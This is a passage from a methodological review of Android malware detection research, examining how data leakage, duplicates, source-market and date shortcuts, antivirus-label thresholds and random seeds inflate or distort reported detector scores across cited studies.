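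Either way, the score is too high for the claim. Arp, Quiring and colleagues say researchers must not remove uncertain apps from the test data but may clean the training data. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* recommends including these apps in both and considering a third class for "potentially unwanted apps".

Recent benchmarks still leave out apps with one to three detections. *McNdroid* does so by using the same cut-offs as *TESSERACT*. It also keeps only apps for which all of its analysis tools, including the one that runs the app, produced valid output, and this cut the collection from about 1.5 million apps to 858,859. The second filter lets the benchmark compare several kinds of features on the same apps. But if malware that resists analysis is more likely to make the tools fail, the filter removes some of the apps that are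 hardest to detect.

### When leakage changes the winner

Inflated scores might be tolerable if every detector's score rose equally, because readers could still see which one was best. Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024) tested this in *R+R* on two public collections. One has apps from 2019 to 2021, described by Drebin's features. The other has apps from 2012 to 2018, described by the features of APIGraph, which groups API calls with similar meanings. About 90% of the apps in each are goodware. Both are split by time, with the first year for training, the next six months for choosing settings and the rest for testing.

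They treated two apps as duplicates if their features were identical. About half of each training set consisted of duplicates, and splitting the apps by date did not keep duplicates out of the test set. In July 2020, the first test month of the newer collection, only 6.3% of the malware remained after they removed every app that duplicated an earlier one. In January 2021, 348 of the 385 malicious apps had identical features, so a detector that misclassified that one combination would have missed 90% of the month's malware.

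The table gives the average monthly F1 of six detectors with and without duplicates. XGBoost adds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The contrastive networks learn to place apps of the same class close together, and the hierarchical one also uses malware families.

| Detector | 2019–2021 apps, duplicates kept | 2019–2021 apps, duplicates removed | 2012–2018 apps, duplicates kept | 2012–2018 apps, duplicates removed |
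|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.467 | 0.415 | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| Support vector machine | 0.636 | 0.466 | 0.760 | 0.697 |
| XGBoost | 0.637 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.690 |
| Plain neural network | 0.662 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.630 |
| Contrastive network | 0.747 | 0.574 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hierarchical contrastive network | 0.684 | 0.567 | 0.733 | 0.660 |

On the older apps, the duplicates inflated most of the scores, but the support vector machine came first and XGBoost second with or without them. On the newer apps, the contrastive network beat XGBoost by 0.11 when the duplicates were included, and a reader would have concluded that the more elaborate method was worth using. Removing the duplicates moved XGBoost from fourth place to first.

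Part of the fall in F1 is unrelated to leakage. Malware has more duplicates than goodware, so removing duplicates lowers the share of malware in the test, which lowers F1 on its own. But the detectors also missed a larger share of the malware among the newer apps, up from 35% to 54% for the contrastive network and from 47% to 66% for the support vector machine, though only from 49% to 52% for XGBoost.

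The comparison also depended on how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method. An earlier study by Chen, Ding and Wagner, the source of the two collections, had found XGBoost weaker but had tried only 10 to 100 rounds of adding trees. Alam and colleagues gave every detector the same budget of 200 random trials and found that using up to 400 rounds improved XGBoost considerably. Unequal tuning isn't leakage, but it can also lead to the wrong conclusion about which method is best. Duplicates in the validation data may lead researchers to choose the wrong settings. For example, giving malware extra weight in training helped XGBoost on validation data with duplicates but could hurt it on the older apps without them.

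Alam and colleagues conclude that well-tuned simple models, XGBoost in particular, consistently outperform complex neural networks. The table supports this for XGBoost, which beat every neural network on both collections after the duplicates were removed, but not for the random forest, another simple model, which came last on both.

*On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues, examined several Android datasets and reached a different result. Larson and Leach report that removing duplicates left the accuracy of detectors trained on labelled apps largely unchanged in that study. They attribute this to the form of the data, because images create copies that feature lists do not have. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the collections with duplicates in *R+R* were also feature lists. It seems safer to conclude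 that the effect varies by dataset and that researchers have to measure it each time.

### The same errors in other sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from fields that had started using machine learning to make predictions, from medicine to political science. Their definition of leakage is broader than the one above and covers any spurious relation between features and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It therefore also includes some shortcuts and unrepresentative tests. They sort leakage into eight types in three groups.

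| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | Reporting the score on the training data |
| | Joint preprocessing | Making extra copies of rare cases before splitting the data |
| | Joint feature selection | Choosing features by how well they work on the whole dataset |
| | Duplicates | The same record in both sets |
| Features the model should not have | Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs for it |
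| Test data from the wrong population | Temporal leakage | Training on data from after the test period |
| | Related cases in both sets | Tissue images of one patient in both sets, for a claim about new patients |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of the test |

Kapoor and Narayanan also looked closely at how political scientists try to predict where civil wars will break out from facts such as a country's wealth, poverty and form of government. Several papers had reported that complex machine learning models did this far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. A systematic search turned up 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, had a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the text and code of those 12 for errors and found leakage in four, the same four that claimed complex models did better. They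 then corrected the errors and reanalysed the data from these four papers.

One paper filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others reused a dataset with values filled in that way, and the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. After the corrections, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading the papers alone would not have revealed these errors.

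Leakage does not seem to favour complex models as a general rule, although Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that such models gained more from the leakage they examined because they have more capacity to fit spurious patterns. In the Android experiments, the support vector machine lost about as much performance as the contrastive network when the duplicates were removed. In the image experiments, simple methods that compare small thumbnails or fingerprints lost more than the neural network did. A method that mostly recognises examples it has already seen will do well on copies, whether it is simple or complex.

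They originally counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest version of the list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, dates from May 2024 and has 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. It includes 22 of the 30 security papers that Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined. Of the 648 papers, 156 come from a single review of legal research, which found problems in all but 15 of the papers it covered.

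These totals show that the problem is widespread, but they cannot be used to estimate its rate across science because the list includes only reviews that found errors. The list probably also undercounts errors in the fields it covers, because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

### Should a realistic test keep the copies?

A serious argument against removing duplicates is that malware writers re-release the same apps and old malware keeps circulating. If most of the malicious apps in a given month are copies, a test without copies leaves out most of the malware a detector would face. Alam and colleagues partly accept this argument. When they retrained their detectors every month, they removed duplicates only within each month, so apps could recur in later months and the detectors had to keep recognising them.

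Both kinds of test can be right, for different claims. Let w be the share of test malware that copies something in the training set, and let R be recall. Then:

R = w × R_copies + (1 − w) × R_new

Suppose a detector catches 98% of copies and 60% of new malware. If half of the malware consists of copies, its recall is 0.79. If the share of copies falls to a fifth, recall drops to 0.68, although the detector is no worse. The combined recall describes one period fairly but overstates how well the detector would do in a period with fewer copies. The two separate recalls are more useful, and researchers can compute them from a single test. Larson and Leach did this for their images, and the network classified 94% to 100% of the copied images correctly on every dataset. On MalNet-Tiny, it was about 21 percentage points less accurate on images that weren't copies, after an adjustment for the mix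 of malware types.

An antivirus company can catch exact copies with a list of known files and repackaged ones with a list of known code, so recall on new malware is the better measure of what machine learning adds. Having many copies in the training set can also make a model worse, because it may concentrate on the largest groups of copies and learn less about the rest. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* points out that attackers could exploit this by building malware from pieces of the rarer variants.

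Keeping the copies is defensible only in a time-ordered test, because in a random split the training copy may be newer than the test app.

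## Were the detectors recognising malware or something else?

A detector can score well on a test that is free of leakage by recognising something other than malware. Suppose a researcher downloads goodware from one app market and malware from another. Apps from the same market tend to share features, such as advertising libraries or links to the market's own web pages. A learning algorithm uses whatever separates the classes in its training data, so it will use these features. The test apps come from the same two markets, so the detector scores well on them too.

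Such a trace is a shortcut. Keeping the training and test sets apart does not help, because both contain the shortcut, and neither does ordering the apps by date. Arp, Quiring and colleagues, who call shortcuts "spurious correlations", give the example of a system for detecting network attacks. If most of the attacks in its training data come from one part of the network, it may learn to recognise a range of addresses instead of attacks.

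### Malware from one market, goodware from another

To test this, Arp, Quiring and colleagues first looked at where the apps in AndroZoo came from. The collection then held over 11 million apps from 18 sources. Roughly 80% of all the apps came from Google Play, but 70% of those that at least ten antivirus scanners flagged came from Chinese markets.

They then built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play, adding 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina to the first and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the second. At least ten scanners had flagged each malicious app. They trained a linear support vector machine twice on each dataset, once with Drebin's features and once with those of OPSEQS, a detector that uses the sequence of instructions in an app's code.

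| Measure | Drebin, Chinese-market malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese-market malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

Drebin's recall fell by 12 points but its accuracy by little more than one, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. For every 1,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless apps, Drebin missed 36 malicious apps in the first dataset and 154 in the second, and raised about 32 and 64 false alarms. Its errors more than tripled, from 68 to 218, but rose only from 0.6% to 2.0% of all apps. Accuracy could not have fallen much further, because a program that calls every app harmless is right 90.9% of the time on this mix. OPSEQS, with an accuracy of 0.948, was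 only about four points better.

The drop in recall does not prove that the detectors used a shortcut, because malware on Google Play has got past Google's checks and may simply be harder to recognise than malware on Anzhi. Drebin's feature weights are better evidence of a shortcut. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of goodware, presumably because many apps link to their own page in the store. That address is a clue to where an app was published and has no bearing on whether it steals text messages.

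Chow and colleagues ran a more direct test. They collected 15,000 goodware and 15,000 malware apps from Google Play, and the same number of each from other markets. They first trained and tested Drebin on goodware from Google Play and malware from the other markets, and its F1 was 0.90. They then tested the same trained detector with the sources reversed, on goodware from the other markets and malware from Google Play. F1 fell to 0.08, while flagging every app would have scored 0.18. The four other detectors in the experiment scored between 0.81 and 0.94 before the reversal and between 0.06 and 0.08 after it.

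The score of 0.08 is useful as a diagnosis rather than a forecast, because no antivirus company will meet apps arranged like that. A detector that had mainly learned signs of malice would not have done worse than flagging every app. The experiment also shows that a shortcut need not raise the score. MalScan, the detector based on call graphs, scored 0.81 with the mixed sources and 0.84 when it trained and tested on Google Play alone. Comparing those two scores would not have revealed the shortcut, but MalScan fell to 0.08 when the sources switched.

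More than half of the 42 Android malware datasets that Chow and colleagues surveyed mix apps from different sources. In the dataset behind the extended version of *TESSERACT*, for example, about 95% of the goodware appeared on Google Play, compared with 49% of the malware. Most of the remaining malware came from Anzhi and AppChina. The evaluation follows the three rules for a realistic test, but its scores may still partly reflect which market the apps came from.

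Even the size of an app can be a shortcut. Tegegn and Rubin paired malware from VirusShare with goodware from AndroZoo, as many published studies do. The goodware averaged 17.5 megabytes and the malware 7.3. They used average precision to measure how well size alone separates the classes. Random guessing scores about 50% on this measure when half the apps are malware. Size alone scored 72.3% for the mixed sources and 51.6% when both classes came from Google Play.

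Mixing sources also hid how much the detectors' performance declined over time. Tegegn and Rubin trained six detectors on two years of apps and tested them on the next two. With Google Play apps only, average recall fell from 80% in the first test year to 67% in the second. With VirusShare malware, it fell from 86% to 84%. Malware changed in both cases, but the difference between the two sources did not, so a detector that relies on that difference will appear to resist drift.

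### What explanation methods found

Researchers could identify the address play.google.com because Drebin is a linear model, whose weights can be read directly. For other models, they use explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) used these methods to investigate why published detectors scored up to 99%. They had noticed that several high-scoring studies paired old malware with new goodware, because malware collections are rarely updated while anyone can download current apps from Google Play.

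One study used ten-fold cross-validation to test detectors on apps from 2010 to 2020, with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless apps for each year. Drebin's accuracy was 92.4% when both classes were spread over the whole period. It rose to 99.3% when the malicious apps came from 2010 to 2012 and the harmless ones from 2018 to 2020, and was 99.1% with the periods swapped.

They then multiplied each feature's weight by its value to get its contribution to Drebin's decisions, and averaged this over the test apps. One of the most influential features was a screen component that displays Google's advertisements, which Google introduced in 2013. When the goodware was newer, this component was a strong sign of goodware, with an average contribution of 0.92. When the malware was newer, it became a sign of malware, with an average contribution of 0.59. The call getDeviceId, which Android discouraged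 from 2017, instead counted towards whichever class was older. Both features meant the same thing in the two experiments, and only the dates of the apps had changed.

Switching the periods after training had much the same effect as switching the markets. Drebin trained on old malware and new goodware classified 14% of apps correctly when tested on new malware and old goodware, while random guessing would get about half right. With the training and test sets reversed, it got 9% right. The problem extends beyond linear models such as Drebin. Two other approaches, one built on a neural network and one on four standard algorithms, also scored above 98% with old malware and new goodware, and explanations of their decisions pointed to the same kinds of dated features.

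Explanations identify which features influence a detector's decisions, but not why. In the experiment where both classes came from 2018 to 2020, a feature that Android had removed or discouraged was among the ten most influential for 90% of the malware and 37% of the goodware. The apps were equally recent, so age cannot account for that gap. Malware writers may reuse old code. They may also use getDeviceId, which returns a number identifying the phone, to keep track of victims. In that case, the call is a real but weak sign of malice that also happens to indicate an app's age.

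Explanations of a model's decisions can be hard to interpret. Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, and found that the symbols it relied on most included brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers. They needed other evidence to interpret this. The placeholders often stood for the sizes of memory buffers, and some sizes occurred almost only in the safe examples (115 of the 116 snippets with a buffer of size 32, for instance). A linear classifier that saw only runs of three symbols caught 96% of the flaws, while VulDeePecker caught 82% at the same false alarm rate. The network had probably learned combinations of symbols peculiar to the dataset, and little about how programs work.

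### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

A 2018 study of a similar problem in medical imaging included a cleaner experiment than any of those on Android. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% of images showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% did. A network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking images by source alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave a score of 0.86 for detecting pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

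They then varied only the rate of pneumonia at the two sources. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, its score rose at home but not in Indiana. The Android experiments changed the malware itself along with its source, so they cannot isolate the effect in this way.

Later work suggests that such traces are hard to remove. In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and the networks did better than chance at both. Knees presumably don't show what a patient eats or drinks, so the networks must have used something correlated with diet, such as the clinic or the patient's sex.

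### When is a correlation a legitimate signal?

Calling a feature a shortcut assumes that it has nothing to do with the task, and people can disagree about what the task is. The market an app comes from really does say something about the chance that it is malicious. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect, where the odds are the number of malicious apps for each harmless one:

odds(malware, given the market) = odds(malware) × P(market | malware) / P(market | goodware)

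In Chow and colleagues' figures for AndroZoo, 29.25% of the malware and 1.64% of the goodware appeared on the Anzhi market, a ratio of about 18. Suppose an antivirus company receives apps from many markets and 10% of them are malicious, so the odds that an app is malware are 1 to 9. If the company's apps resemble AndroZoo's, the odds for an app from Anzhi are about 2 to 1, a probability of 66%. The company should therefore take an app's market into account, as should an app store that accepts apps already published elsewhere.

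The same correlation is no evidence that a method can find malice in an app's code. The company could look up an app's market in a table, so the method deserves no credit for finding it. The correlation would not help Google's reviewers, because every app they check is submitted to the same store. A malware writer who learned that a link to play.google.com makes a detector more likely to label an app as goodware could easily add one.

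A stricter rule would accept only features that are part of the harm itself, but it would exclude almost everything detectors use, since permissions and API calls only correlate with harm. Song, Xiong and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach on these grounds in *From Signals to Behaviors*. Uploading files in the background is normal for a backup app but spying in an app that offers no backup, so they argue that a detector has to establish what an app does and whether its user would expect it. Their own system, PRAXIS, uses a language model to suggest attacks an app might carry out, searches the code for functions that would carry them out, and judges the result against the app's advertised purpose.

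In a test on harmless apps that request many permissions, PRAXIS wrongly flagged 13%, while the detectors it was compared with flagged between 54% and 80%. Permissions that a detector legitimately learned to associate with malware mislead it on these apps as badly as a shortcut would. PRAXIS's 13% is still far above the 1% that Drebin's designers considered acceptable, though these apps were chosen to be difficult.

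Whether a feature is legitimate also depends on the test. *Name2Pkg* (2026) presents a screening method that reads only an app's user-visible name and its package name and looks for mismatches between them, as when a fake banking app uses a bank's name. Names are fair evidence for a method presented as using nothing else. But the harmless apps in its evaluation date from March to September 2023, and the malicious ones from October 2023 to June 2025. Without harmless apps from the later period, nobody can tell how much of the score comes from mismatched names and how much from changes in how developers name apps.

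Arp, Quiring and colleagues recommend that researchers state the objective in advance and check whether what the model has learned fits it. One way to check is to remove the suspected shortcut and retrain. They tried this on two systems that identify programmers by their style, using 1,632 files in which 204 contestants had solved the same eight programming problems. Many contestants pasted the same personal template into every file, including code they never used. Removing the unused code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%. When the systems were retrained on files without it, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The files did contain evidence of style, but the systems had made little use of it because the templates were easier to learn.

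For Android, Chow and colleagues recommend taking malware and goodware from the same market and reporting results for each market separately. Their dataset, Hypercube, uses only Google Play apps, and *More Is Never Less*, which tests on an extended version with 224,965 apps, describes it as the least biased public dataset for the task. Results from Google Play alone may not apply to other markets, since Drebin trained on Google Play apps scored only 0.27 on apps from elsewhere. Using a single market also leaves other shortcuts available. On Google Play apps alone, a classifier that Tegegn and Rubin built to read only package names performed almost as well as the established detectors.

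## Does correcting the known errors give a trustworthy score?

Most studies of these errors correct only one or two at a time. Tegegn and Rubin tried to correct five in a single experiment: duplicates, unreliable labels, mixed sources, random splits and unrealistic shares of malware. They then measured how well six published detectors did on apps from 2011 to 2023.

### Six detectors on thirteen years of apps

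Finding working detectors was hard. Only 27 of the 158 published tools had public code. Two of those have to run each app, and most of the servers that the old malware contacted have shut down. Of the other 25, 15 did not work without major repairs. From the remaining ten, Tegegn and Rubin picked two for each kind of feature:

- Drebin and RevealDroid use lists of an app's properties. RevealDroid counts API calls and the system calls made by native code.
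- MaMaDroid and MalScan use the call graph. MalScan measures how central sensitive API calls are in it.
- InterpretDL and DetectBERT work from the compiled code itself. InterpretDL draws it as a grey image, while DetectBERT passes it through a language model.

The main collection has 115,558 apps from AndroZoo, half of them malicious in every year. Tegegn and Rubin stopped at 2023 because AndroZoo had fewer than 100 usable malicious apps for each later year. They kept only the latest version of each app and took both malicious and harmless apps from Google Play. To label the apps, they looked up each one on VirusTotal again in January 2025 and discarded those with one to four detections. A second collection still has the flaw of mixed sources, since it pairs 35,754 malicious apps from VirusShare with as many harmless ones from AndroZoo.

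Training on two years and testing on the next two gives ten splits of the AndroZoo collection and eight of the VirusShare one. The table shows the AndroZoo results when half the test apps are malware.

| Training years | Test years | Average F1 | Lowest and highest detector | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 2013–2014 | 65.1% | 55.7–71.5% | 56.3% |
| 2012–2013 | 2014–2015 | 70.6% | 57.9–83.8% | 63.6% |
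| 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 | 75.0% | 66.6–78.5% | 65.9% |
| 2014–2015 | 2016–2017 | 65.5% | 61.7–69.7% | 52.8% |
| 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 | 85.5% | 79.5–89.8% | 81.3% |
| 2016–2017 | 2018–2019 | 88.3% | 82.5–92.6% | 85.1% |
| 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 | 87.5% | 84.5–91.6% | 83.5% |
| 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 | 79.0% | 71.3–93.6% | 70.4% |
| 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 | 93.5% | 90.5–95.4% | 94.0% |
| 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 | 91.9% | 90.2–93.5% | 86.6% |

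The average score varies by 28 points across the rows, even though the method was the same in each. A program that flagged every app would get an F1 of 66.7% on these tests, and the average detector did worse than that on two of the ten splits. The choice of detector mattered less than the choice of years, since the standard deviation between detectors on the same split averaged 4.6 points. More training data did not necessarily help, as the split with the most training apps (34,620, from 2014 and 2015) had the lowest recall.

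That split also had the steepest decline. The detectors caught 74.9% of the malware from 2016 but only 31.1% of the malware from 2017, a loss of 43.8 points in a year. The average loss over the ten splits was 12.9 points. Accuracy on goodware fell by only 2.6 points in the same split, which suggests that the detectors tend to classify unfamiliar apps as harmless. Of the apps that Drebin or RevealDroid misclassified in that split, 72.9% were misclassified by both, so combining detectors would probably help little.

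All these scores are for tests in which half the apps are malware. When only one tenth were malware, F1 fell by 19.7% on average. On AndroZoo, the fall ranged from 11.5% for MaMaDroid to 26.0% for RevealDroid. On average, the detectors caught 73.9% of the AndroZoo malware and wrongly flagged 8.9% of the goodware. At those rates, precision would be 0.89 if half the apps were malware and 0.48 if one tenth were, so in the second case more than half of the alarms would be false.

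Scores were higher with malware from VirusShare, where average F1 ranged from about 82% to 93%. The paper's results table seems to have its VirusShare rows in the wrong order, since the figures printed as F1 exceed both precision and recall, which is impossible. The range given here comes from the row whose values are consistent with F1.

Another recent replication reported far more encouraging results. Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2026) reimplemented 18 studies from 2013 to 2023, tested them on a balanced set of 124,000 apps and found accuracies above 98%. Using one dataset for every method makes the comparison fairer. But a balanced set has a far higher share of malware than any app store, and testing on one dataset doesn't measure how much the scores would change with apps from other years.

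### A classifier that reads only package names

Tegegn and Rubin built a naive baseline, a deliberately simple method, to test how much of these scores depends on understanding an app. Every class in an Android app belongs to a package, whose name the developer chooses. The baseline, SIM, lists the names of an app's packages and ignores the code inside them. From an app with the class App.OrderBuzz.Cache, for example, it records App.OrderBuzz. It keeps the 1,000 names most informative about the label and trains a linear support vector machine on them.

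SIM's F1 was on average about five points below that of Drebin, the best of the six detectors overall. On the split that uses 2018 and 2019 data for training, SIM beat all six.

Tegegn and Rubin conclude that the scores depend heavily on correlations that have little to do with malice. The experiment shows that a high score is possible without any information about what an app does. It does not show that Drebin gets its score the same way, although Drebin's features include the names of an app's components, which usually contain package names. Package names may also be more informative than they seem, since many identify bundled libraries, and an app's advertising library gives some information about its business. But a malware writer can rename a package without changing what the app does, so a detector that relied on the names would be easy to fool.

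*Name2Pkg* provides some evidence that names carry a real signal, though it uses a different kind of name, the single package name that identifies an app on the phone. One of its comparison models used only this name and trained only on harmless apps, so it could not have memorised the names used by malware families. It still scored 0.930 at ranking malicious apps above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance, and caught 69.2% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 5.1%. Some malware has package names that look like random letters, which such a model would rate as unusual. The apps came from a South Korean bank, and the researchers kept only those whose names were mainly in Latin letters. This removed 45.6% of the harmless apps and 66.1% of the malware, so the result may not hold for the excluded apps.

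App size is an even cruder baseline. It separated the classes fairly well on the VirusShare collection but, on average, hardly at all on the AndroZoo one. In the three earliest AndroZoo splits, malware was larger than goodware on average, and in all the later ones it was smaller. Depending on the split, size alone had an average precision between 44.1% and 62.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Taking both classes from one market therefore removes most of this shortcut on average, but not in every period.

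### Two datasets that follow the rules and disagree

Tegegn and Rubin varied the years, while Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, the first version of *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two datasets over the same years, 2014 to 2018. The datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, come from leading security conferences and are named after the papers that introduced them. Both satisfy the three rules for a realistic test from *TESSERACT*, but five detectors scored higher on APIGraph every time.

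The table lists the main differences between the datasets, then each detector's AUT, which is the average of its monthly F1 scores. Each AUT figure is a mean over four splits, each with one year for training and the next for testing, with the standard deviation in brackets. RAMDA is a neural network, and so is HCC, the hierarchical contrastive network from *R+R*.

| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
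| Date used to order apps | First submission to VirusTotal | Date stored with the compiled code |
| Detections required for malware | 15 | 4 |
| Main sources of malware | VirusShare | Google Play, Anzhi and AppChina |
| Apps from 2014 to 2018 | 241,611 | 259,230 |
| Drebin | 0.86 (0.04) | 0.70 (0.06) |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 (0.03) | 0.68 (0.11) |
| MalScan | 0.72 (0.09) | 0.56 (0.16) |
| RAMDA | 0.73 (0.09) | 0.57 (0.11) |
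| HCC | 0.90 (0.02) | 0.71 (0.07) |

The gap is 0.16 to 0.21 for every detector. The paper's revised version changes some of these figures slightly. For example, it gives Drebin 0.72 on Transcendent. Chow and colleagues examined five choices that the rules leave to the researcher as possible causes of the gap: the type of date, the years, the app market, the antivirus threshold and the size of the dataset.

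### Dates and years

An app's date can be the day its developers built it or the day people could first download it. To test whether the choice matters, Chow and colleagues trained the five detectors on Transcendent apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 and 2018, once using the stored build dates and once using the dates on which AndroZoo collected the apps. For Google Play apps, the collection date is a good substitute for the publication date, with a median difference of five days. The scores stayed fairly level with build dates, but all five detectors declined more during 2017 and the first half of 2018 when the collection dates were used.

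They also measured how familiar the test malware was, using what they call family overlap:

Φ = (malicious test apps whose family also appears in training) / (all malicious test apps)

In Transcendent, the overlap with the 2014 malware fell steadily from year to year, while in APIGraph it showed no clear trend. APIGraph may therefore be the easier test because more of its malware belongs to families the detectors were trained on. This measure is only as reliable as the family names, which come from antivirus products. Bai and colleagues report that about 19% of the Drebin dataset's family labels changed when researchers scanned it again.

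The choice of years, or temporal luck, affects Transcendent much more than APIGraph. DeepDrebin's AUT on Transcendent was 0.52 when it trained on 2016 and 0.82 when it trained on 2017, but on APIGraph it stayed between 0.84 and 0.92. Temporal luck cannot explain why APIGraph gives higher scores, since the table uses the same years for both datasets. But any single split of Transcendent could be very misleading, as the thirteen years of AndroZoo results also suggest.

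### Markets and thresholds

Differences in which market the apps came from probably explain much of the gap. In APIGraph, almost all the goodware appeared on Google Play, but only about 10% of the malware did, and 82% of the malware appeared on VirusShare. Detectors trained on APIGraph had consistently low false alarm rates, as we would expect if they were recognising Google Play apps. On Transcendent, the rates varied much more.

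Even when the malware and benign apps come from the same market, a detector trained on one market does badly on another. Drebin scored 0.78 when it was trained and tested on Google Play, and 0.66 when it was trained and tested on other markets. When it was trained on the other markets and tested on Google Play, it scored 0.42. Training on an equal mix of the two gave 0.74 on Google Play and 0.66 elsewhere, close to Drebin's scores when it was trained and tested on the same market. Testing on a mix of markets gives a score between those for the separate markets, depending on the proportions, which is a reason to report each market separately.

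The antivirus threshold had a less direct effect. Raising it from 4 to 15 hardly changed the family overlap but changed where the malware came from, because apps with many detections are more likely to come from VirusShare. A threshold of 15 also leaves out most suspicious apps, since only 14% of the AndroZoo apps with any detections have at least 15.

The first version of the paper recommends a threshold of 4, and the revised version lowers it to 2 to include more of the existing malware. This makes the labels less reliable, since Salem found that thresholds between 3 and 6 did best. A low threshold adds both harder apps and mislabelled ones, so a fall in the score could come from either or both.

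### How large a dataset has to be

An existing method called DADA uses pollsters' margin-of-error formula to set the number of Android apps to sample. Chow and colleagues used DADA to draw their random sample of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, then changed the method in two steps. They first applied the formula to malware and goodware separately, so that both classes were large enough. They then added goodware until it outnumbered malware nine to one. The table gives averages over three samples of each kind and, for comparison, the F1 of a program that flags every app.

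| Sampling method | Malicious apps | Harmless apps | Drebin's AUT | Range over five detectors | Flagging every app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 206 | 26,741 | 0.09 | 0.01–0.11 | 0.02 |
| Separate samples of each class | 19,645 | 26,946 | 0.59 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.59 |
| Separate samples, one tenth malware | 19,645 | 176,805 | 0.43 | 0.27–0.46 | 0.18 |

The highest scores are the weakest evidence that the detectors recognise malware, because a program that flagged every app as malware would match them. The scores in the last row are lower, but they are better evidence because they are well above what that program would score there.

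They also varied little between samples, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. A larger sample reduces random error but cannot correct for a biased source. APIGraph and Transcendent each have more than 240,000 apps, yet the results on them still differ.

The five choices also affect one another, as the link between threshold and market shows. The experiments establish that each choice can change a dataset or a score, but not how much each contributes to the gap between APIGraph and Transcendent.

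Comparing the two studies suggests that much of the problem remains. Both took recent apps only from Google Play. When Tegegn and Rubin tested on apps from 2022 and 2023, half of them malware, every detector they could run, including Drebin, had an F1 of at least 90.2%. In the other study's sample from 2021 to 2023, which was 42% malware, Drebin's AUT was 0.59. The studies used different thresholds for malware (five detections or two), types of date and lengths of training period, and they summarised F1 differently. Any of these differences might explain the gap, and someone who read only one of the papers would have no reason to suspect it.

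### Training the same detector five times

A score can also change when the data, code and settings stay the same, because a neural network starts training from random weights generated from a number called a seed. Alam and colleagues ran the hierarchical contrastive network of Chen, Ding and Wagner with five seeds, using the published code, data and best settings. The network retrains every month on newly labelled apps. The best run had an average monthly F1 of 79.26% and the worst 68.65%, a difference of 10.6 points. The share of malware these two runs missed differed by 13.9 points.

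If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five runs are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, so a gap of 10.6 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. This is only a rough estimate, but it equals the average standard deviation between different detectors on one of Tegegn and Rubin's splits. When a paper compares one run of a new network with one run of an old one, the difference may therefore be mostly chance.

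Duplicates make scores vary more between random seeds. In January 2021, when nearly all the malware in the newer *R+R* collection had identical features, a plain neural network scored 93.7% and 94.0% with two seeds and between 21.4% and 24.8% with the other three. Removing duplicates reduced this variation, but the network's standard deviation across seeds still exceeded five points in four of the test months.

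Variation also depends on the method and the training data. A support vector machine gives the same result every time because it has no random step in these experiments. The hierarchical contrastive network, retrained monthly on the newer collection without duplicates, had a standard deviation of 0.27 points when its initial training included the six months before the test, and 3.38 when it did not. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation for each experiment, and Alam and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several seeds.

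### What strict cleaning removes

Each correction also removes apps that a detector would encounter in use. Tegegn and Rubin acknowledge that keeping one app per package name can wrongly exclude repackaged malware, since a malicious copy may have the same name as the original. Requiring goodware to have no detections at all excludes harmless apps that one antivirus product flagged by mistake. These apps are probably among the harmless ones most likely to cause false alarms, so even the 8.9% rate may be too low. Tegegn and Rubin accepted these exclusions to remove the known biases.

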